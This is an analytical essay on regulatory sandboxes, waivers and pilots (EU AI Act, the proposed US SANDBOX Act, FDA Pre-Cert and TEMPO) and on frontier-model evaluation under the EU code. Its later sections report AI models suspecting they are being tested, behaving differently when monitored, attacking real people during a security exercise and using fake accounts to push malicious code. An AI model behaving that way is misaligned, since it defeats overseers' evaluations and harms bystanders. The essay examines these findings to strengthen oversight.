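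The Omnibus also widened access to real-world testing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the new provisions from 2 August 2026. *Article 60a* covers products with their own safety laws, such as cars and aircraft. Tests must comply with those laws, except where a requirement would prevent the test. The exception is useful because a rule written for human drivers can make it illegal to gather evidence about a driverless car. But a safety requirement may then be set aside before the evidence exists, so a lot depends on how strictly authorities interpret what a test needs.

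According to the European Commission's *Article 58* page, the Commission must adopt detailed rules on who can join a sandbox, how authorities monitor and terminate participation, and how the sandbox plan and exit report work. Under a Commission draft, authorities should share results so that regulators can learn from them, while keeping participants' information confidential. It is unclear whether the Commission had adopted a final version by early December 2026. The rules could fix the exit report's main weakness by requiring authorities to list every test a provider ran and its result.

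### The proposed US SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked businesses to name rules that hinder AI, would run the programme. The bill covers agencies' rules and guidance, including rules Congress specifically ordered an agency to write.

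The bill requires an applicant to name each rule it wants waived, explain why, and describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. The applicant must also explain how the potential benefits outweigh the risks. Those benefits can include jobs, innovation or the company's own "operational efficiency", so a product doesn't have to benefit its users to qualify. The bill does not require test results, and a company could complete the application before running a pilot.

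The definitions of harm are narrow too. A "health and safety risk" must be "likely" to cause bodily harm, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. On an ordinary reading, a fault that kills one user in 10,000 is not likely to kill any particular user, though it would probably kill someone in a service with 100,000 users. "Economic damage" means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. If a financial app steered savers into an overpriced fund, their losses would probably not meet that definition, although the steering might count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the bill covers separately.

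OSTP's director would have 14 days to forward an application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension, and would have to consult companies and technical experts. If the agency missed the deadline, the director would presume that it did not object.

An agency that refuses a waiver must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request. The applicant only has to describe the risks. An agency may find it hard to estimate the probability of harm from a product it has never tested, especially if the developer holds the data. The applicant can appeal a refusal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the applicant has dealt with the agency's concerns and can approve the waiver over the agency's objection.

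The overruled agency might keep some leverage, because a waiver takes effect only after the company signs an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The bill has no provision for what happens if the agency head refuses to sign.

The director can also apply for a waiver without any company asking for one. If the application succeeds, any company may apply to use the waiver by signing an agreement and meeting any further requirements the director sets, so one decision could relax a rule for a whole industry.

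### Ten years of renewals

A waiver under the SANDBOX Act would last two years and could be renewed for two more years up to four times, for a total of ten years. The director "shall grant" a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and cannot correct the breach. The company would not have to show that its product was safe or benefited anyone during the first two years.

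If an incident harms a consumer, the company must report it within 72 hours of when it occurred. That is strict for a visible accident, but if a diagnostic tool misses a cancer, the patient may not find out for a year, long after the deadline. The company must also file reports 40 days after the waiver starts, 30 days after its halfway point, and 30 days before it ends. These reports cover the number of consumers, adverse incidents and unexpected risks. The company doesn't have to use a comparison group or an outside evaluator, although the director can inspect its records.

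The director can revoke a waiver only if the company breaches its agreement and fails to correct the problem within 30 days, or longer if the director allows it. If a product injures people even though its developer has followed the agreement and reported every injury on time, the bill gives the director no express power to end the waiver early. The agreement could solve this by setting a maximum harm rate and making it a breach to exceed that rate. Utah's AI office has a simpler solution, because it can end an agreement for any reason.

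Waivers could also lead to permanent changes. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on the list through a faster procedure. The companies that volunteered for waivers may differ from those that would operate after a repeal, just as Opower's first partners differed from its later ones. The bill does not require the director to check for such differences before recommending repeal.

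Supporters see shifting the burden of proof as the bill's purpose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* quotes the Abundance Institute praising the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators". The committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* argues that outdated or inflexible rules hold developers back. An agency can block a useful product for years by not answering, and a deadline would stop that. Consumers would keep their right to sue, and companies would have to tell them that the product was experimental.

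Critics object most to the director's power to overrule agencies, and *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump* reports their alarm that this would let a White House office override independent agencies that protect consumers. The bill clearly creates that power. The suggestion of bribery is a prediction about how officials would use it, which the bill's text can't confirm or rule out. But even an honest director would have a conflict of interest, because they would judge safety appeals in a programme whose stated purpose is to encourage AI development and create jobs.

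Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, describes the bill as part of a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. The bill has made little progress, even though Cruz chairs the committee that has to consider it. Congress Docket's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) shows that the bill went to that committee on the day he introduced it and had seen no further action by June 2026.

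### Pre-Cert, which assessed companies instead of products

The FDA had already looked for a lighter way to regulate health software. In July 2017 it began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot because its existing rules, designed for hardware that rarely changed, were a poor fit for apps that a company might update every few weeks.

Under the Pre-Cert model, the FDA would assess the developer by examining its "culture of quality", then give its products a faster review and monitor how they performed in use. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends*, the model included a step to decide whether a product needed review before sale. One advantage over a product pilot is that evidence about how a company finds and fixes faults remains relevant after an update. But a careful company can still release a dangerous product, and its general record may be weak evidence about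 the safety of a new kind of software.

The FDA tested the idea cautiously. According to *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022), staff first applied the lighter system to products the agency had already reviewed. They then planned to compare ordinary reviews of new products with mock reviews under that system, to see whether the mock reviews gave enough information to judge safety and effectiveness. Every product still went through the ordinary process, so a mistake in a mock review could not put an unsafe device on the market. Although the comparison covered paperwork rather than patients' outcomes, it directly tested whether reviewers could do without the information that companies wanted to omit.

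The test included too few products. Only nine companies took part, because US law requires White House approval before an agency collects identical information from ten or more. The FDA also limited formal use of the new approach to De Novo classification, its route for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and few of the nine companies' products qualified.

De Novo also prevented the FDA from confining the pilot to its participants. When the agency approves a device this way, it sets conditions for that device and for later ones that are substantially equivalent, so any special conditions for a Pre-Cert product would have applied to competitors that had never joined. Yet the pilot had too few products for the agency to learn much from it.

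The FDA also had no power to demand more information than the law already required. Companies volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare. Brief summaries of a company's assessment left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially if they had not seen the assessment.

The agency ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that its approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that a permanent programme would need new legislation. Enzyme's *FDA Pilot SaMD Precertification Program Offers Few Insights* (2022) notes that three senators had questioned the legal basis in 2018. Pre-Cert was too small a test to show much about whether lighter review was safe. The FDA deserves some credit for not adopting the scheme just because it had spent five years on it.

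### TEMPO's offer to device makers

The FDA's current pilot, TEMPO, relaxes enforcement while companies collect evidence. It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that began in July 2026 and pays for measurable improvements in patients with conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The FDA's enforcement discretion covers a device only when ACCESS patients use it.

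The FDA says that a company in TEMPO may ask for relief from the requirement for authorisation before sale and from the rules on informed consent and ethics board review. The agency decides case by case, so a participant may not get everything it requests. But the consent and review rules exist to protect people in research, and TEMPO's main purpose besides access is to produce research data.

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) lists information that would help the agency choose participants, including safety data, a plan for reducing risks, proposed performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, and a timetable for seeking full authorisation. Companies should also propose regular reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress. The FDA will reject devices with a potential for serious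 risk to patients.

On paper, the FDA asks for more in its TEMPO pilot than Utah did of Doctronic, because it wants a statistical plan in advance. But each company proposes its own goals, and the notice does not specify what happens if the company misses them. The FDA could strengthen the pilot considerably by publishing each company's goals and analysis plan before the results come in.

The notice also does not ask for a control group, which could be a serious problem for the conditions TEMPO covers. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and patients often join a programme after an unusually high reading. If *μ* is the average for this type of patient, *x* is the first reading, and *r* is the share of the variation in readings that comes from lasting differences between patients, the expected second reading with no treatment is:

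*μ* + *r*(*x* − *μ*)

Suppose the average is 140, *r* is 0.6, and a patient joins with a reading of 160. The expected second reading is 140 + 0.6 × 20, or 152, so a useless app would appear to lower that patient's blood pressure by eight points. Depression scores can mislead in the same way, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. A maker could control for this by giving the device to a randomly chosen half of new patients immediately and to the rest three months later, then comparing the two groups before the second group starts.

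### The first four participants

The FDA plans to admit up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. On 22 July 2026, it announced the first, Dexcom, whose programme combines glucose monitoring with AI-generated advice. MedTech Dive reported that by late August the FDA had added Cadence, which makes a tool for managing high blood pressure, and two mental-health companies, Limbic and SonderMind. No later admissions or results were readily available by early December.

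Admission to the TEMPO pilot does not mean that the FDA has approved a device. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, interprets Limbic's admission more generously, as the FDA's agreement that the company had enough clinical evidence to go on the market. Giese's consultancy sells advice on getting AI devices through the FDA. Both statements can still be true, because TEMPO requires only a reasonable expectation that a device could help.

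Limbic has published the most evidence of the four. Its product, Unpacked, provides talking therapy for depression and anxiety through phone calls with an AI voice. Clinicians supervise each patient and receive safety alerts. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the chief executive says the company sent the FDA more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies, but the public cannot see which of those studies persuaded the agency.

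The most relevant public study randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary AI model, or the same model with Limbic's added controls. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. Limbic's version scored 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, against 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. Results varied much less across the four underlying models tested with Limbic's controls than without them, which is useful evidence that the product could still work well after a change of model.

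Limbic's study is much better than the urgent-care comparison behind Doctronic's pilot, because it tested the task the product performs and hid the source of each transcript. But as Giese points out, the scale measures the quality of a session, and one session cannot show whether a patient recovers. The volunteers had also reported no risk of harming themselves. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, but a patient can develop them during treatment, and the system then has to detect them.

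Limbic's published test of its risk detector leaves that question open. The detector scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines the share of risky messages it catches (*R*) with the share of its warnings that are right (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A detector that catches 69% of risky messages, with 69% of its warnings right, scores 0.69, as does one that catches 90% with only 56% of its warnings right. The second would be far safer for patients but would give clinicians more false alarms. The score may also be too high if the test data included examples that Limbic used to tune the detector. A patient whose message is missed may still be identified, since clinicians review sessions and the patient may give several signs. Even so, the FDA should ask for the two percentages separately, along with the number of patients in danger whom everyone missed.

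Limbic also examined 19,674 real conversations from its earlier products, mostly by having an AI model score them. Clinicians independently scored 128 of the transcripts. Automated scoring allows monitoring of far more sessions than clinicians could read, but the scores are a surrogate for clinicians' ratings, which are themselves a surrogate for recovery.

Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports critics' complaint that TEMPO companies largely set their own safety limits, including which patients to exclude. The FDA chooses participants and can reject a weak plan, but it publishes only the final list of exclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed a company's proposal. MedTech Dive notes that patient groups have asked the FDA for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

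Financial incentives could also bias the results. Limbic set up its own medical group, so the organisation that Medicare pays for better outcomes also supplies the device and collects data on it. Paying for outcomes gives a company reason to help its patients, but also to enrol people who are likely to improve anyway. Medicare plans to adjust outcomes for patients' risk, publish them for each participating organisation, and remove organisations that perform badly. This is a valuable outside check, but an organisation's overall results won't show how much its device contributed.

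### What makes relief end

An expiry date protects the public only if the developer needs new evidence to continue past it. The EU's limit on real-world tests is fairly strong because it stops the test after a year at most. The SANDBOX Act's two-year limit is weaker because a company that has followed its agreement can expect a renewal whatever its results. Doctronic's agreement with Utah allows only one extension.

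TEMPO has no stated end date. Companies start collecting data when they enter the market, which avoids one cause of late confirmatory studies for drugs, but a company with disappointing results would still have a reason to delay applying for authorisation. The FDA's notice includes no rule ending relief if a company falls behind its proposed timetable, and no procedure for withdrawing it. Enforcement discretion only describes what the FDA intends to do, so the agency could presumably change its mind, but companies and patients would not know what would prompt that.

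In the table, "silent" means the law, bill or official notice has no rule on the point, though an individual plan or agreement could still include one.

| | EU sandbox | EU real-world testing | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Pre-Cert (ended 2022) | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Silent | Silent | Silent | None set | Company proposes goals; silent on missing them |
| Control group | Silent | Silent | Silent | No patient control group; compared lighter and ordinary review | Silent |
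| Independent check | Authority supervises and writes the exit report | Authority approves the plan, sometimes by silence, and can inspect | Agency reviews the application; director can inspect records; silent on outside evaluation | FDA assessed companies and still reviewed products | FDA receives the data; silent on outside evaluation |
| Publication | Exit report only if provider and authority agree; annual summaries | Register entry public only if the provider consents | Annual report to Congress with programme materials; trade secrets protected | FDA published its findings | Participants listed; Medicare publishes organisations' outcomes; silent on device results |
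| Expiry | Limited period that the authority can extend; no fixed maximum | 6 months, plus up to 6 more | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | No relief granted | Silent |
| Revocation | Authority can suspend if no effective mitigation is possible | Authority can suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions | Only for an uncorrected breach of the agreement | No relief granted | Silent |

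## Lighter testing of frontier AI models on the developer's evidence

Sandboxes and device waivers mostly cover products with one main purpose, such as marking exams or treating depression. A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so no pilot could cover everything people will do with it. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that make the most capable models. These companies can avoid some of the duties by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, and they gather most of the evidence themselves.

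### The "similarly safe or safer" provision

The duties concern "systemic" risks, meaning harms large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet the duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

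Before selling a model, a company that has signed must assess at least four risks: that the model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enables large cyber-attacks, manipulates people on a large scale, or escapes human control. The company tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on it financially and are not under its control.

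The company can skip the outside evaluators for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To serve as a reference, a model must have gone through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on sale before the chapter came out in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well, which the chapter assumes if the company built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

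- The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark, a quick standard test. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, for example in their tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably foresee materially raising the risk. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially risen.

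A model that passes needs no outside evaluation of that risk before release. The company also need not give outside researchers free access to study the risk afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly report updates that its most capable models otherwise require. The company must still assess the model itself, but it need not repeat earlier work that remains appropriate. It must also explain to the AI Office how the model met the conditions.

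A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searches for them early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company has put Model A through the full process and now wants to sell Model B, a smaller and cheaper version. The company runs two benchmarks for each risk, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

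| Risk | Model A | Model B | Known differences | Can the company skip outside evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 44%, 55% | 41%, 52% | None | Yes |
| Manipulation | 36%, 60% | 35%, 60% | None | Yes |
| Cyber-attacks | 57%, 49% | 55%, 66% | Extra training on code | No |
| Loss of control | 30%, 42% | 28%, 40% | Trained to finish long tasks without asking for help | Probably not |

Model B fails on cyber-attacks because the chapter requires every score to be no higher, so a fall on one benchmark cannot offset a 17-point rise on the other. Its loss-of-control scores are fine, but a model trained to finish the job without asking may be more likely to ignore a restriction that gets in its way. The company could argue that the new training makes no material difference, but it would also be the first to judge that argument.

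The manipulation scores look like a clear pass, but even identical scores can hide a real difference. If the second benchmark has 400 questions and chance affects the two scores independently, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The 95% range is therefore about seven points either way, so Model B could really be several points better at manipulation than Model A. Narrowing the range to one point either way would take about 18,000 questions, though fewer would be enough if both models answered the same questions and tended to fail on the same ones. A company that treats "no statistically significant difference" as "negligible" could pass more easily with a small, noisy benchmark than with a large one. To prevent this, the chapter requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, but it doesn't give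 a figure.

Small increases in risk could also add up. If Model B served as the reference for Model C, and C for D, each could be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them failing. The chapter appears to rule this out, because a reference must have completed the full assessment and these models would have skipped part of it. The exception is any model on sale before July 2025, which may never have had a full assessment. This exception matters less as time passes, since few companies will want to launch a flagship that scores no higher than a model from early 2025.

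Suppose researchers discover, three months after Model B's release, that Model A gives far more help with weapons than its maker believed. Model A is then no longer a safe reference, and the company has up to six months to find another reference for Model B or complete the work it skipped. Model B can stay on sale in the meantime unless the company concludes that its risks are unacceptable.

The idea behind the provision is sound, because expert evaluators are scarce and should not spend a month on a model weaker than one they have already examined. The third condition is the weak point, because it depends on what the company knows. Quick benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, but a change in training may alter what the model tends to do, and a company that has not looked for changes in behavior will not know about them.

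Nobody has to approve the company's judgement before the model goes on sale. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the release date, but if it believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report doesn't have to include the case for "similarly safe or safer" status, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the company's reasons for not having it tested externally.

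The full report must include at least five random samples of the model's answers or actions from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, five random samples will show no misbehavior 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any serious risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has used a similar argument outside the EU code. In 2025 it published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. The company called the risk very low but not negligible, and argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic gave drafts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

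METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged that a report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly, with some exceptions. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a section on AI research in the company's February risk report, whose conclusion it did not think was adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

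Faster research affects safety because it gives a company less time to test each model and makes old assessments go out of date sooner. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read both the public and private versions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

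METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and two amounts to 11 days of progress at the old pace, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

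The public wording was defensible on its own, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's doubt. That omission is a mild form of the reporting bias that distorted the antidepressant literature. Anthropic had a numerical threshold, which Utah's prescription pilot lacked, but it also decided which side of the threshold to report being on, and a company in that position will be tempted to round in its own favour.

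### What METR saw and what readers could see

METR's review drew on unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff based at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

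Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore checked Anthropic's records and reasoning but did not repeat the company's tests, so a mistake in how Anthropic scored a benchmark could have carried over into METR's analysis.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

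Because the range is so wide, readers need to see the rest of the evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. According to Brinsa, METR recorded this reason without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

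Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A document explaining why its research has sped up would help rivals do the same, which is a bad outcome for anyone worried about the pace of AI. But the company also gains commercially from keeping this information secret, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company's lead. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

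METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are relying on METR's word, which is more than they would know from an ordinary company report.

How much companies withhold also varies with the subject of the review. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, no company's redactions removed information important to the conclusions. Outside review is therefore possible without heavy redaction.

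A regulator could read material withheld from the public. Under the EU code, companies must give the AI Office their reports without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions. This access is valuable, since METR learned of the doubt omitted from the public version of Anthropic's August report by reading the private version. But even an unredacted report is the company's own account. The AI Office can ask for detailed records of the company's evaluations, and would need staff who know what to look for in them.

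METR also published its review late, on 5 November, 113 days after the August report's cut-off date of 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, the progress it made in those 113 days would previously have taken more than seven months.

### When a model suspects a test

Test results matter only if the model behaves similarly when people use it. The EU code calls this external validity and requires companies to ensure it. Other products have the same problem. For example, results from Opower's first ten sites were a poor guide to results at later ones. But unlike a household at a pilot site, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

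In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to sabotage a task.

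That figure does not show that the model behaves worse after release. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. It might also suspect tests in nearly all its real work, in which case the evaluations would resemble real use. To judge whether suspicion matters, evaluators need to know how often it occurs in ordinary use and whether it changes the model's behaviour.

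The finding makes a clean test record weaker evidence that a model will behave safely in use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and then in 5% of cases. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%, of them. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real uses, it will misbehave in 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, of those, which is 20 times the rate in testing.

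The rule of three shows roughly how much evidence is lost when a model suspects it is being tested. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving, the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it has no such suspicion, and the limit for those cases is 3/40, or 7.5%. Even 7.5% may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the 40 tests that raised no suspicion may have been the easiest ones.

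AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

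Experts disagree about how to interpret good results in these conditions. Anthropic and AISI both found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was the most aggressive they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations could be true, and separating them requires either tests that are hard to distinguish from real work or records of real work.

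Bad results are easier to interpret. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

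They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is not real. This seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a failed test on the grounds that the model suspected it was being tested, though an evaluator can reasonably discount a pass on those grounds.

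Evaluators can at least measure how well a model tells an evaluation from real deployment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did so for four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and also tested whether the models would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants in an AI company. A company that claims "similarly safe or safer" status could report both results for the old and new models. If neither model sabotaged research but the new one is much better at recognising tests, its result is weaker evidence of safety than the old model's.

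### The case for internal evidence and the case for access

Companies have good reasons to do much of this testing themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish all the information behind its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model could also leak or misuse it.

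Speed is another reason to rely on the developer's evidence. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. A company that releases a minor update every month could hardly wait that long each time. Its own staff can test a model throughout training, and they know how the model works and where earlier versions failed.

These are reasons to keep outsiders few and carefully chosen, and Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion. In October 2026 it announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's, to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access, and might hesitate to publish a harsh review if the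 company could refuse access next time.

That risk is real because much of this access is voluntary. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company released the model in September after giving it only to American vetting organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British institute (AISI). This may have had more to do with politics than reluctance, since the US government had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation that summer, and AISI did test a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. But an evaluator that sees only some models can't easily tell whether a new one is as safe as the last.

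Evaluators also want access because results alone are becoming harder to interpret. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that models' awareness of being tested undermines the basis for relying on evaluations and will become harder to detect as models improve. Evaluators cannot tell a well-behaved model from one that recognised the test by looking only at the final score, but they have a better chance if they can read the model's reasoning and run new variations of the test.

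In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks private access to the evidence for a few experts is not enough. She points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. It is also hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Other researchers can improve the methods only if they can see the evidence.

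Her argument is strongest for the design of tests and the reasoning behind a conclusion, which a company can often publish without revealing how it trains its models. It is weaker for details that would help someone build a weapon or speed up a competitor. The EU code makes a similar compromise for outside researchers who study a model after release. They may publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The company need not give these researchers free access to study a risk for which it has classed the model as "similarly safe or safer", so a wrong classification also shuts out some of the people most likely to discover the mistake.
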